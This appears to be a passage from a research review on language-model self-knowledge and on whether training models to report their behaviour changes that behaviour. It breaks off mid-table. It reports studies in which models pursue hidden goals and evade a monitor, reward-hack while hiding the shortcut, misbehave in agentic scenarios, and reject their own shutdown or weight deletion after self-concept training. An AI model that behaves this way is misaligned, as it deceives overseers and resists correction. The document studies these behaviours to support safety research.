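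Patients in studies of insight may also rate themselves after every session. If the health trials are a fair guide, these questionnaires probably produced little of the patients' improvement. But most of those trials asked people a single set of questions about something like a screening appointment or a vaccination. Answering questions about one's marriage every week for a year is closer to monitoring, which could have a larger effect.

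## Do language models know how they behave?

Language models can often describe a tendency that researchers have just trained into them. They are much worse at predicting their ordinary behaviour, and their correct predictions are mostly true of AI models in general.

### Describing a newly trained tendency

The best-known evidence that models can know something about themselves comes from *Tell Me About Yourself*, by Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned models on choices between a risky option and a safe one, such as a 50% chance of a large reward or a smaller reward for certain. They trained some models only on examples where the risky option was chosen. The examples never labelled either option as risky or described the model. When the researchers asked these models about themselves, without showing them any of the choices, the models tended to describe themselves as risk-seeking.

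This design rules out two easy explanations. The models could not have inferred the tendency from their past choices, because those choices were not in the prompt. They also could not have repeated what people had written about them, because the tendency did not exist until training created it.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of the experiments with open models. They asked a model trained to take risks whether it preferred risk or safety and how it would rate its attitude to risk from 0 to 100, and all of its answers matched its training. A second model, trained to write code with security flaws, acknowledged this in 82% of its answers. They trained other models to get a user to say a secret word without saying it themselves, and about 70% of those models' answers showed knowledge of the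 word.

To test whether such training just makes a model more likely to report any fault, the researchers isolated the change that risk training had made to a model's internal activity and applied it while asking the model about its code. Only about 20% of the answers then described the code as insecure, so most of the effect was specific to the tendency the model had learned.

Self-reports can also change as a model gains and loses a tendency. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions. The models became broadly harmful, producing insults and dangerous advice, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then trained the models on the correct answers, and repeated this with insecure and then secure code.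 Across 15 models, those that rated themselves as more harmful usually were more harmful, with a rank correlation of 0.79.

However, the self-ratings recovered more fully than the behaviour. On scales from 0 to 1, the trivia models' average harmfulness fell from 0.71 after the first training to 0.43 after the second, while their self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The two scales are not directly comparable, because the harmfulness score counted only the worst of ten answers to each prompt. But the original models scored below 0.1 on both, so the retrained models' self-ratings had nearly returned to their original level while their behaviour had not.

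### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Knowing that one likes risk is fairly crude self-knowledge. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report how heavily they weigh each feature of a choice. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each of whom always chose between things of one kind. Macbeth, for instance, was always buying a flat. Each character had five random weights between −100 and +100, and took whichever option had the higher score:

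score = (*w*₁ × *a*₁) + (*w*₂ × *a*₂) + … + (*w*₅ × *a*₅)

Each *a* is how much of a feature the option has, and each *w* is the weight on that feature. Suppose Macbeth cares about only two features, with a weight of +80 on natural light and −40 on ceiling height. A flat that scores 0.5 for light and 0.2 for height gets 40 − 8 = 32. One that scores 0.3 for light and 0.9 for height gets 24 − 36 = −12, so he buys the first.

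The training included 50 choices by each character but never stated the weights. Plunkett and colleagues worked out from new choices which weights each model was using, and asked the model in separate conversations to state them. The stated and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The models couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. When the researchers asked the original models the same questions, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01.

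Further training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to about 0.75. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of in people is about 0.80.

The models also made choices for 100 new characters, whose preferences the training had never covered. Even before any training in reporting, the weights the models stated correlated with the weights they used at 0.46 and 0.40. These correlations may reflect knowledge of their own ordinary behaviour, but common sense could also explain them. If a model assumes that most buyers want more light, it will choose brighter flats and also say that light is important. Another model could give the same report about it and be just as accurate. This part of the study did not control for that possibility.

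### Predicting ordinary behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar included such a control in a much broader test. Their nine evaluations of behaviour covered sycophancy, demographic bias, reward hacking (scoring well by a shortcut the designers did not intend), lying under pressure and several other problems. They tested six small or mid-sized models and three larger ones. They ran the larger models both with and without step-by-step reasoning and counted these as separate entries, which made twelve in total.

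Each evaluation has multiple conditions. In the sycophancy test, a condition is one subject from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. For example, a model answers twenty questions on law, and its rate for law is the share of its correct answers that it abandons when the user objects. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict these rates and correlated the predictions with the measured rates across conditions. A high correlation means that the model predicts well which subjects it is most likely to give in on, even if its predicted rates are too high or too low overall.

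One of the models was Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. When the researchers described the situation and asked how often it would cave, it answered 0% for every subject. It actually caved more in some subjects than in others, and its constant answer didn't distinguish between them, so it scored zero. When Llama saw the exact exam questions, its predictions improved to a correlation of 0.20. The average caving rate of the other models was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.37.

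The same was true on average across all the evaluations and models:

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| Model asked about AI in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| Model asked about itself, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
| Model asked about AI in general, shown the exact test items | 0.28 |
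| Average of other models' answers about themselves, shown the exact test items | 0.35 |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the exact items helped, but asking the model about itself did not. With the items in view, the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance, so the general question may not be better than the one about the model itself. But it is at least about as good, which would be surprising if models knew much about themselves in particular.

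### Why ask about AI in general?

We can tell whether a correlation of 0.24 reflects modest self-knowledge by comparing it with the score for the general question. Here are invented figures for a chatbot's caving rates in four subjects.

| Invented caving rates | Geography | Biology | Law | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| Chatbot's prediction about itself | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
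| Chatbot's prediction about AI in general | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |

The chatbot's predictions about itself and its predictions about AI in general both correlate with its behaviour at 0.85. The high correlation may therefore reflect only a general tendency of AI models to cave more readily on questions where the right answer is open to argument. Unusually, this chatbot caves more in law than in philosophy, and neither set of predictions includes that. If the chatbot had self-knowledge, its predictions about itself would get law right and so be more accurate than its general ones.

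The bottom rows of the earlier table need careful reading because averaging many models' answers partly cancels out individual errors, which gives the average an advantage over a single model's answers. A fairer test is to compare each model's predictions about itself with its own behaviour and with other models' behaviour. When the models could see the exact items, their predictions correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

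A model can have knowledge specific to itself only if it behaves differently from other models. Models differed little in one evaluation, which asked them to predict their accuracy in each exam subject, because they mostly find the same subjects hard. By contrast, Blandfort and Pawar estimate that about 97% of the reliable variation was specific to the individual model in a test where an airline's service agent faces pressure to break company policy. Models' predictions of their own behaviour in that test had a correlation of only 0.11 with what they did, even though they saw how each conversation began. But the test had only seven conditions per model, and forecasting a long conversation from its opening is hard.

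Asking a model about itself still gave no benefit when Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the description of the situation in the third person. The original description addressed the model as "you" even when the final question was about AI in general, so the model might have answered the general question by imagining what it would do itself. In the third-person version, with the exact items in view, the question about the model itself scored 0.37 and the general one 0.38.

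After the researchers adjusted for how the other models behaved, the predictions a model made while seeing the exact test items still had a small correlation with its own behaviour (0.12), mostly from the sycophancy and bias tests. Some of this correlation could reflect self-knowledge, but it could also come from general clues in the questions that the other models' average behaviour didn't capture.

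### Flattering answers

Models did rate themselves more favourably than AI in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves. Seeing the exact items reduced the gap to 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the tests they had planned.

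A flattering answer can be at least as accurate as an unflattering one. Given only a description, models underestimated their own rate of reward hacking by just 2 points on average, but overestimated the rate for AI in general by 31. In agentic misalignment tests, however, models predicted rates of misbehaviour near zero even when shown the whole scenario, while measured rates reached 85% in some scenarios where a model could let someone die.

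When asked whether they would behave in a certain way, models often state a policy, such as "I would not do that", and give a rate of exactly zero. When asked about AI in general, they are more likely to estimate a frequency. They may know their own rates and hide them. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar asked some models only how many of the behaviours on a list they would show, so that they didn't have to say which ones. Predictions derived from these counts were no better than chance. Ignorance is therefore the more likely explanation, but the researchers acknowledge they can't fully rule out deliberate misreporting.

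Larger models did not clearly describe their own behaviour more accurately than smaller ones. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, their self-reports scored 0.02 higher, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. But the larger models' predictions fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own, which suggests that any improvement is in knowledge of AI generally.

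### Do models know how they differ from one another?

Blandfort and Pawar's main measure would miss self-knowledge that is only about how a model compares with others. A chatbot might correctly report that it caves more than other chatbots do, but not which subjects it caves on most. Contreras (2026) came closer to testing this by comparing models with one another in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*.

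In one study, 25 language models answered 300 questionnaire items written for the study about habits typical of chatbots, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each model answered every item 30 times. The answers were very consistent and grouped into five traits. 151 people then rated samples of the models' actual responses on the same traits. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

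The ratings were imperfect, but good enough that accurate self-descriptions would have correlated with them at 0.55 or more. The models' self-descriptions were most clearly wrong about caution, where the correlation was −0.14 even though raters saw stable differences in how cautious the models were. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but raters judged it slightly more guarded than average.

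Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but with only 25 models even this could be due to chance. A model can describe itself the same way every time and still be wrong, so consistency is poor evidence of self-knowledge.

### Why trained-in tendencies are easier to report

The two sets of results are consistent if models can report a tendency that recent training has pushed in one clear direction, but not the varied habits that make up their ordinary behaviour.

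Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined a model's internal activity to see what it learns in the risk experiments. They used an adapter to train Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on either risky or safe choices. The adapter shifted the model's activity along almost the same line whatever the text, even in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In the model trained on safe choices, the words most closely associated with this shift included "cautious" and "lowering". When the researchers trained a single constant shift instead of an adapter, the model described its attitude to risk just as well.

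One push towards a general concept can therefore produce both the choices and the self-description, like the third factor discussed earlier for insight and change. The statement "I am risk-seeking" became true of this model with the training. But the model need not have examined its choices to produce the statement, and nothing suggests that the statement makes those choices riskier. A model pushed towards risk might even describe all AI models as risk-seeking, so the general question would be a useful check here too.

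Ordinary behaviour often depends on details that no general concept captures. In one example from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), another Gemma model explained a piece of code and got the range of the code's output wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. The code had two inputs named "max" and "min", which suggested a range that the arithmetic didn't produce. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts. A model could hardly describe this habit from a general idea of what sort of assistant it is.

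Karvonen and colleagues also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. In earlier studies, these tools had helped investigators find tendencies that researchers had deliberately trained into models, but here they did not help predict how changes to a prompt would affect ordinary behaviour. Trained-in tendencies may simply be easier to detect, whether by asking the model or by using an outside tool.

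Conditional habits seem harder to report, even when training creates them. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. It learned to do this almost perfectly but mostly failed to report having a trigger. Betley and colleagues had more success with a similar test, so such reports are possible. Still, a chatbot that gives in on questions about law but not geography is more like the model with a trigger than one that always takes risks.

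Blandfort and Pawar suggest this is because a model processing a question is already computing its answer, so it may have some information about that answer. That process doesn't compute how often the model would give in across a thousand conversations. This could explain why the models in *Looking Inward*, after training, predicted features of their own single answers better than other models could. But even for single answers, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for privileged self-access as mixed. Pretraining also includes a great deal of text about AI assistants, and models' usual training doesn't reward them for keeping track of their own habits.

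Plunkett and colleagues' results fit this explanation less well. Their models reported 500 separate weights with some accuracy, which one general push could not explain. But the training had covered each character's choices directly, and the researchers asked about the same kind of choice, so the models didn't have to summarise their behaviour across very different situations.

*The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) found a similar contrast in preferences. Models wrote descriptions of themselves, and the researchers gave each description to a different model to see whether it would make the same choices as the first. Descriptions of ordinary preferences did not improve the match on average. When a model was instructed to follow particular preferences, its self-description passed them on almost as well as the instructions did. This second result is weaker support than it may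 seem, because the model could paraphrase the instructions in front of it.

A direct test would be to train models to give way on some subjects and stand firm on others, then ask them to predict how often they give way and how often AI in general does. If their predictions about themselves were more accurate, ordinary behaviour would probably be hard to report because no recent training has singled it out. If they were no more accurate, the more likely reason would be that behaviour that changes with the situation is hard to summarise.

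### When a report is not about the speaker

Suppose the woman who avoids conflict knows only what she read in a magazine, that people often learn this habit from angry parents. She can't learn from the article that she gives way when her husband raises his voice but stands up to her sister, so it can't help her notice when she could act differently.

Most of what models say about their ordinary behaviour seems to be just as general, and somewhat flattering. So a chatbot that says it doesn't give in to pressure, and then gives in, is a poor example of insight failing to change behaviour, because it never had the insight.

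The models trained to take risks describe themselves accurately, but the same training produced both the descriptions and the risk-taking. To find out whether self-knowledge changes a model's behaviour, researchers need to give the model an accurate description of a habit it already has, then measure the habit again.

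## Does training a model to report its behaviour change that behaviour?

Training a model to report its behaviour often changes the behaviour, but mostly as a side effect. In two experiments that measured both misconduct and admissions of it, models learned to admit far more misconduct but misbehaved about as often as before. Lying is different, because a model that learns to report honestly is already lying less.

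### Reports that go out of date

Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four open models on records of each model's own measured behaviour. All four became better at predicting that behaviour, but the training also changed it. The researchers call this a fixed-point problem.

Suppose the caving chatbot gives in to 40% of objections, and its developer trains it until it reliably says "I give in about 40% of the time". This training changes the weights that also produce its answers to users. Afterwards it gives in only 25% of the time, so the report it learned is now false.

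The developer could go back to the original chatbot and train it to say 25% instead, then measure again.

| Invented example | What the developer trains the chatbot to say | How often it then gives in |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 40% | 25% |
| Round 2 | 25% | 22% |
| Round 3 | 22% | 21% |
| Round 4 | 21% | 21% |

In round 4 the statement is finally true, and the rate of 21% is a fixed point, meaning that another round would not change it. Real training might never reach a fixed point, because the rate could swing up and down from round to round. The procedure also doesn't favour a lower rate, and the chatbot could just as easily have come to give in 55% of the time.

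Blandfort and Pawar ran one round, using yes-or-no questions about 151 kinds of behaviour to measure each model's bias towards "yes". Suppose "yes" expresses a trait in half of the questions about it, and "no" expresses it in the other half. A model that expresses the trait 70% of the time in the first half and 50% in the second has a bias of 20 percentage points. This bias varies between models much more than the plain rate of agreement does, so a model can't predict its own bias well from general knowledge about AI alone.

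In training, each model saw a few example questions and learned to state how often it said yes to questions like them. The researchers then tested it on 40 kinds of behaviour that the training had left out.

| Model | Correlation of predictions with own behaviour, before training | After training, with new behaviour | After training, with old behaviour | Size of change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
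| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 27 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 12 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 points |

Alibaba's Qwen model is the clearest case of an outdated report, since its predictions fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Llama's behaviour changed most, and its predictions fitted the new behaviour better. This suggests the opposite of Blandfort and Pawar's claim that the trained Llama partly describes the model it used to be.

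Correlations can also fail to show that a report is outdated. If the chatbot's caving rate fell by 15 points in every subject, its old predictions would correlate with its new behaviour as well as they had with the old, even though each prediction was now 15 points too high.

The last column gives the size of each change but not its direction, so it doesn't show whether the models became more or less inclined to say yes. A separate test of demographic bias gives one clue. The average behaviour of other models predicted how Llama, Gemma and Qwen behaved better after training than before, so these three had become more typical, while DeepSeek had become less so.

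A model's self-reports can therefore become more accurate because the model has started to behave more like other models. On the bias test, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.22. The correlation between its behaviour and predictions based only on other models rose by 0.13, so about 0.09 of the gain might be self-knowledge. For Gemma, the equivalent figure was larger, at 0.29 of a 0.41 gain.

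The gains were also narrow, with no consistent improvement in self-reports about sycophancy or exam accuracy. Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the training from *Looking Inward*, in which models learn to predict features of their next answer. Llama's accuracy on that task rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its reports of its general tendencies and its behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. A chatbot could therefore learn to predict its next reply without learning how often it gives in to users.

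People's behaviour can also change when they keep track of it, as Harkin and colleagues found for people who monitored their progress towards a goal. But those people wanted to reach the goal, and they could see from monitoring how far they had to go. The models were not trained to say yes less often. Almost any fine-tuning changes a model somewhat, so the drift may be unrelated to the content of the reports. Researchers could test this by training a second copy on the same questions with another model's rates as the answers. If both copies changed in the same way, the content of the reports would probably not be the cause.

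### Reports that follow behaviour

Guo and colleagues ran a similar experiment while studying how models explain the effect of a hint. They mainly used Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

The researchers first gave the model an exam question with "Hint: A" added, then the same question without the hint. If the model answered A with the hint and B without it, the hint had changed its answer. They used each pair of answers to write a correct explanation for the model to give when asked how its answer would change without the hint. In this example, it should reply that its answer would change to B. If both answers were the same, it should reply that its answer would not change.

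The researchers then trained the model on these explanations while discouraging any change in how it answered the exam questions. Training aimed to make this total as small as possible:

total loss = error in explanations + *λ* × departure from original answers

The first term is large when the model gives the correct explanation a low probability. The second is a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities for each exam answer move away from the original model's. The strength of the penalty, *λ*, was 1 in the main experiment, and setting it to 0 removed the penalty.

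Some answers changed anyway. The researchers therefore tested the trained model with and without hints again, and wrote a second set of correct explanations based on its new behaviour. This let them calculate two scores:

- Behavioural match is the share of questions on which the trained model gives the same answers as the original, both with and without the hint.
- Explanation match is the share of the trained model's explanations that are exactly right. The researchers calculated it once against the original model's behaviour and once against the trained model's own.

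The two sets of correct explanations sometimes differ. Suppose the hint used to change the model's answer from B to A, but the trained model now answers B either way. It was trained to say that removing the hint would change its answer, which is no longer true. When the two sets differed, the trained model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79% of the time.

The same happened in 82% of disputed cases in a test of whether the model judged people in Reddit stories differently when the story was in the first person rather than the third. In a test of whether the user's stated role affected what the model refused to do, it happened in 63% of disputed cases, which is the weakest of the three results but still favours current behaviour.

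Behaviour drifted further without the penalty. During training on the exam questions, behavioural match settled at about 86% with the penalty but fell to about 54% without it. The effect also reversed, in that the model trained without the penalty gave explanations that fitted the original model's behaviour better than its own.

Guo and colleagues also checked whether the trained model's new behaviour was simply easier to explain. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen to explain it, and the copy did so correctly 78.5% of the time. The trained model explained its own behaviour correctly about 88% of the time, so it had an advantage over an outside model.

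### Did explaining the hint weaken it?

With the penalty in place, the hint seems to have had about as much influence as before. Individual answers changed, but the share of each kind of outcome stayed roughly the same. The model might have stopped following the hint on one question and started on another. This is only weak evidence that explanations have no effect on behaviour, because the penalty was meant to prevent such an effect.

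The run without the penalty is more suggestive. Almost all the drift was in answers to questions that included the hint, so training the model to explain the hint's influence did affect how it responded to hints. However, behavioural match counts an answer as changed whether the hint gained or lost influence, so the score doesn't show whether the model became more or less sycophantic.

The study also tested whether the content of the explanations mattered. The researchers replaced some or all of Qwen's explanations with explanations of how a Llama model behaved. The two sets agreed on only 53% of examples. If a model's behaviour moves towards the way it learns to describe itself, Qwen should have become more like Llama, but it did not. Whatever share of the explanations described Llama, Qwen's behaviour matched its original behaviour on about 80% of questions and Llama's on about 55%.

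The penalty pulled Qwen towards its old behaviour here too, so a version without it would be a harder test. Qwen's explanations fitted its own behaviour better than they fitted Llama's, even when all the training explanations came from Llama. But the share that correctly described its own behaviour fell from 88% to 69%.

Models' explanations of their behaviour also changed when other training changed that behaviour. In one run, Guo and colleagues trained a model on the original explanations and, at the same time, on warm, empathetic conversations, which tend to make models more sycophantic. The model's behaviour shifted and its explanations shifted with it, although nobody had updated the explanations in the training data. In another run, a model learned answers to nonsense questions without seeing any explanations of those answers, but it still explained its behaviour on these questions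 correctly about 90% of the time.

In these runs the behaviour changed first and the report followed. Tjelle and colleagues' study of patients with OCD is a rough parallel, since the patients' insight improved during a treatment that targeted their behaviour.

To see why reports and behaviour moved together, the researchers used activation patching. They paired questions that had the same hint but different correct explanations, because removing the hint would change the model's answer to one question but not to the other. They then copied the model's internal activity at one point in processing the first question into the same point in processing the second. They measured how far this pushed the model's answer and how far it pushed its explanation towards those for the first question.

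They repeated this at many points in the model. In the model trained with the penalty, the effects on answers and explanations had a correlation of 0.89, so points that strongly affected one usually strongly affected the other. Without the penalty, the correlation was 0.53.

This suggests that the better explanations drew on the same internal activity as the answers, but it doesn't show that explanations influence answers. The researchers intervened on activity that came before both, so that activity is more like the third factor that might produce both insight and improvement in therapy. To test whether the report itself influences behaviour, they would have to change what the model says about a hint without changing the shared activity, then see whether the model treats the next hint differently.

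It also isn't clear when explanations will follow behaviour. When the researchers added random errors to the training explanations, the model's explanations followed its current behaviour as long as at least 70% of the training explanations were correct, and accuracy collapsed at 60% or below. But varying the speed of training produced some results that didn't fit their account. The method also needs a model whose behaviour varies. A model that refuses every harmful request, whatever the user's role, can score perfectly by always saying that the role makes no difference.

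### Admitting a hidden goal

A model may also know what it is doing and lie about it. In that case, training it to be honest is less like giving a patient insight than like persuading her to tell her therapist what she has been hiding.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half of them, the model gave a false answer, then admitted it was false when the user asked whether it was true. In the other half, it gave a correct answer and confirmed it.

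The researchers then gave the model longer tasks with a hidden goal. In one, it organised a day trip for a user while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. It had been instructed to keep this goal confidential. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether it had a hidden goal and scored its answers from 0 to a perfect 1, using a measure that combines how many hidden goals the model admits with how many of its admissions are true. The original model scored 0 because it always denied having such a goal, and the trained model scored 0.98. When asked follow-up questions, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

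Li and colleagues measured the misconduct as well as the admissions. The trained model completed its hidden goals and evaded an automated monitor about as often as before. They ran each task only 20 times under each condition, so they could have missed a modest change, but they found no change in misconduct comparable to the very large change in admissions.

The obvious explanation is that the hidden goal was in the model's instructions throughout, and the training never taught the model to reject such goals. Similarly, the woman who avoids conflict might admit to her therapist that she has been agreeing with him to keep him happy, then go home and agree with her husband for the same reason.

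As a side effect, the training reduced how often the model followed the developer's instructions when they conflicted with a user's, from 72% of the time to 61%. This may partly explain the confessions, since the model had to break an instruction to make them, but the researchers doubt that it is the main reason. They traced the drop to the model's practice in giving false answers, not in admitting them.

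### Why honesty training needs something to correct

Most of the benefit disappeared when Li and colleagues left the false answers in the conversations but trained the model only on the admissions. The model then revealed no details of its hidden goal in any task.

This is probably because honesty training helps only where the model would otherwise have lied. Before any training, GPT-4.1 correctly judged whether one of these simple answers was true 99% of the time, so training it to do so gave it almost nothing to learn. After it was trained only to give false answers, its accuracy fell to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. Training it to admit the errors then had some dishonesty to correct, and the correction carried over to hidden goals.

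The benefit also depended more on what the model believed than on what was true. The researchers chose very hard questions on which GPT-4.1 kept giving the same wrong answer. Training it to call that answer false, which was correct but contradicted its apparent belief, mostly removed the benefit. Training it to call the answer true restored much of it. The model seems to have learned to say what it believed, which is honesty but not necessarily self-knowledge.

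*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (2025), by Rowan Wang and other researchers at Anthropic, tested models that had a stronger tendency to lie. Training on honest self-reports raised their average honesty from 27% to 52% in five new settings. In three of the five, the researchers had first trained the models to lie. For example, a model trained to lie about one fact might lie about it less after training on honest reports about unrelated things.

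In this case, training in reporting changed behaviour in situations the training had not covered. But the percentages cover only lies, not any other misconduct that a lie might conceal. A model that becomes more honest about its sycophancy may be just as sycophantic as before. The training and the test were also closely related, since a model that reports something it believes to be false is lying.

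### Do models that admit a shortcut take it less often?

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied both whether a model took a shortcut and whether it admitted doing so. They gave a small Llama model exam questions with cues that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. The model reasoned in writing before it answered, so it could either mention the cue's influence or follow the cue without saying so.

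At first the model almost never mentioned the cue. The researchers found cases in which a cue had changed its answer, and had another model rewrite the reasoning to say so. They then fine-tuned one group of models on the rewritten reasoning, a method called verbalisation fine-tuning. They trained a second group to ignore cues, and a third group had neither kind of training.

All three groups then went through reinforcement learning with a faulty reward. On nine-tenths of the questions, it rewarded the wrong answer that the cue pointed to. These are the averages for five cues that the earlier fine-tuning had not covered:

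| Training before the faulty reward | Followed the cue, before | Admitted it, before | Followed the cue, after | Admitted it, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 8% | 99% | 11% |
| To admit cues | slightly over 10% | 43% | 99% | 94% |
| To ignore cues | 2.5% | 4% | 99% | 1% |

The models that learned to admit the shortcut did not take it less often. Before the faulty reward they took it slightly more, and afterwards every group took it almost every time. What changed was how often a person reading the reasoning would miss it:

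undetected shortcuts = share of answers that follow the cue × share of those that don't admit it

This is about 6% of all answers (0.99 × 0.06) for the models trained to admit cues and about 88% (0.99 × 0.89) for those with no earlier training.

The 99% figures are a poor test of whether admitting a cue's influence restrains a model, because the reward was strong enough to overwhelm almost any restraint. In a fairer comparison, Turpin and colleagues also left three cues out of the faulty reward. The models still learned to follow these cues, but less consistently. Models trained to admit cues followed these three no less often than models with no earlier training (72% of the time, compared with 69%), and mentioned the influence in 74% of these cases.

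Before the faulty reward was introduced, training directly on behaviour worked much better, cutting the use of cues from 10% to 2.5%. This improvement also disappeared after training with the reward, when the models trained to ignore cues followed them as often as the others did and admitted it least.

These results do not rule out that an admission could restrain a model. The edited reasoning acknowledged the cue and then gave the wrong answer anyway, so training on it taught the model to do both. Training on reasoning that acknowledged the cue and then disregarded it would be closer to what therapists hope for, but it would also train the better behaviour directly. Turpin and colleagues warn that on harder tasks, encouraging models to discuss shortcuts might lead them to shortcuts they would not otherwise have found.

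The admissions also became less informative. Early on, a model might write that a cue was pushing it towards D although its analysis favoured B. By the end, it usually wrote only that it had a hint. It also mentioned a cue in almost every answer, which happened to be accurate because it was following one almost every time.

### What happens when developers punish the admission

Turpin and colleagues advise developers against penalising the shortcuts that a model admits. They cite 2025 work by Baker and colleagues in which strong pressure on models' written reasoning taught them to hide shortcuts instead of giving them up.

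Suppose a penalty halves the number of shortcuts a model mentions in its reasoning, but the model takes just as many as before. Someone who read only the reasoning would conclude that the model's behaviour had improved.

A patient whose therapist looks disappointed whenever she mentions giving in to her husband might likewise learn to mention it less, and the therapist might think she was improving. This is also a reason to be cautious about any study of insight that relies on what patients tell their therapists.

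### Keeping the behaviour fixed

One way to avoid the fixed-point problem is to keep the training in reporting separate from the model that acts. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a removable adapter trained to make a model report behaviours it learned in fine-tuning.

With an adapter, the invented chatbot could keep giving in to 40% of objections. The developer would attach the adapter, ask the chatbot how often it gives in, and remove the adapter before the next user arrived. An answer of 40% would still be true of the chatbot that users talk to.

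The chatbot with the adapter attached is a slightly different model, and it might cave more or less often. Its report is useful only if it describes the chatbot without the adapter, so the developer should test the report against that version. The developer should also check that the report is not merely true of chatbots in general. If the adapter stayed on while users talked to the chatbot, the fixed-point problem would return.

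Li and colleagues tried a related arrangement without an adapter. The original GPT-4.1 carried out the tasks, and a copy trained to admit errors answered questions about the transcripts as if it had done the work itself. The behaviour could not change because the model doing the tasks had received no new training. The copy was slightly worse at detecting hidden goals than a trained model that had done the tasks itself, and much worse at giving the details. It was easier to mislead with a harmless cover story, but it still did much better than the original model.

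If the report is kept separate from the behaviour, the model that acts never receives the report, so it can't benefit from self-knowledge. But the separation would allow a cleaner experiment. A researcher could use the adapter to get an accurate report, remove the adapter, and put the report in the unchanged chatbot's instructions. A second group of conversations would begin with an equally long report about a different chatbot, and a third with no report. The weights would be identical in all three groups, so any difference in caving would have to come from the instructions. If the chatbot caved less only when given the accurate report about itself, that would be good evidence that self-knowledge can change what a model does.

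## Does a new self-description change what a model does?

Training a model on a new self-description can change what it does, but most of the evidence concerns what models say they want or what they choose in imaginary situations. The clearest change in action was that models trained on the everyday reactions of someone who feels incapable were more likely to answer "I don't know" to factual questions than models trained on the opposite reactions. Other self-descriptions changed little beyond what models said about themselves.

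These self-descriptions are not true when training starts, whereas Blandfort and Pawar used records of real behaviour. This training is therefore closer to suggestion than to insight.

### Three grades of evidence

Researchers use the word "behaviour" for outcomes of very different strength. They fall into three grades, from weakest to strongest:

- A stated preference is what a model says it is like, wants or feels. The chatbot says that it cares about sticking to correct answers.
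- A choice in a described scenario is the option a model picks in a situation that exists only in the prompt. The prompt describes a user who insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the chatbot picks "politely disagree" from a list.
- An action is the behaviour itself. A user insists on Sydney, and the chatbot either keeps to Canberra or gives in.

Everything a chatbot does is text, so it can be hard to tell a scenario from an action. A useful test is whether the behaviour that matters has taken place. It has when a chatbot abandons a correct answer under pressure, even if the user was a researcher, but not when a chatbot approves its own shutdown in a made-up scenario, because nothing is shut down.

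### Teaching a model what "I" refers to

When a chatbot says "I", the word could refer to its file of weights, the process running the current conversation, or something more abstract. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on five different answers: the weights, the running process, the family of related models, the goal and the preferences. Each answer had its own set of 1,200 short dialogues, which stated what the model was, what would count as the same model and what would end it. Another AI model checked that no dialogue stated or implied a wish, an intention or a value judgement.

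The researchers then described an operator who proposes to end one of these five things and leave the others alone. The change would not affect the model's work, and the model had to approve or decline it. Hao and Ho report that models trained to identify with one of the five things were more likely than untrained models to reject ending it, by between 8 percentage points (for goals) and 52 (for the running process).

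The paper's own results for each model do not fit that comparison. They give these average rejection rates:

| What "I" refers to | Proposal | Untrained models | Models trained on this answer | Models trained on the other four answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Replace the weights and delete every copy | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| Running process | End the process | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| Model family | Delete the rest of the family and develop no more | 39% | 82% | 58% |
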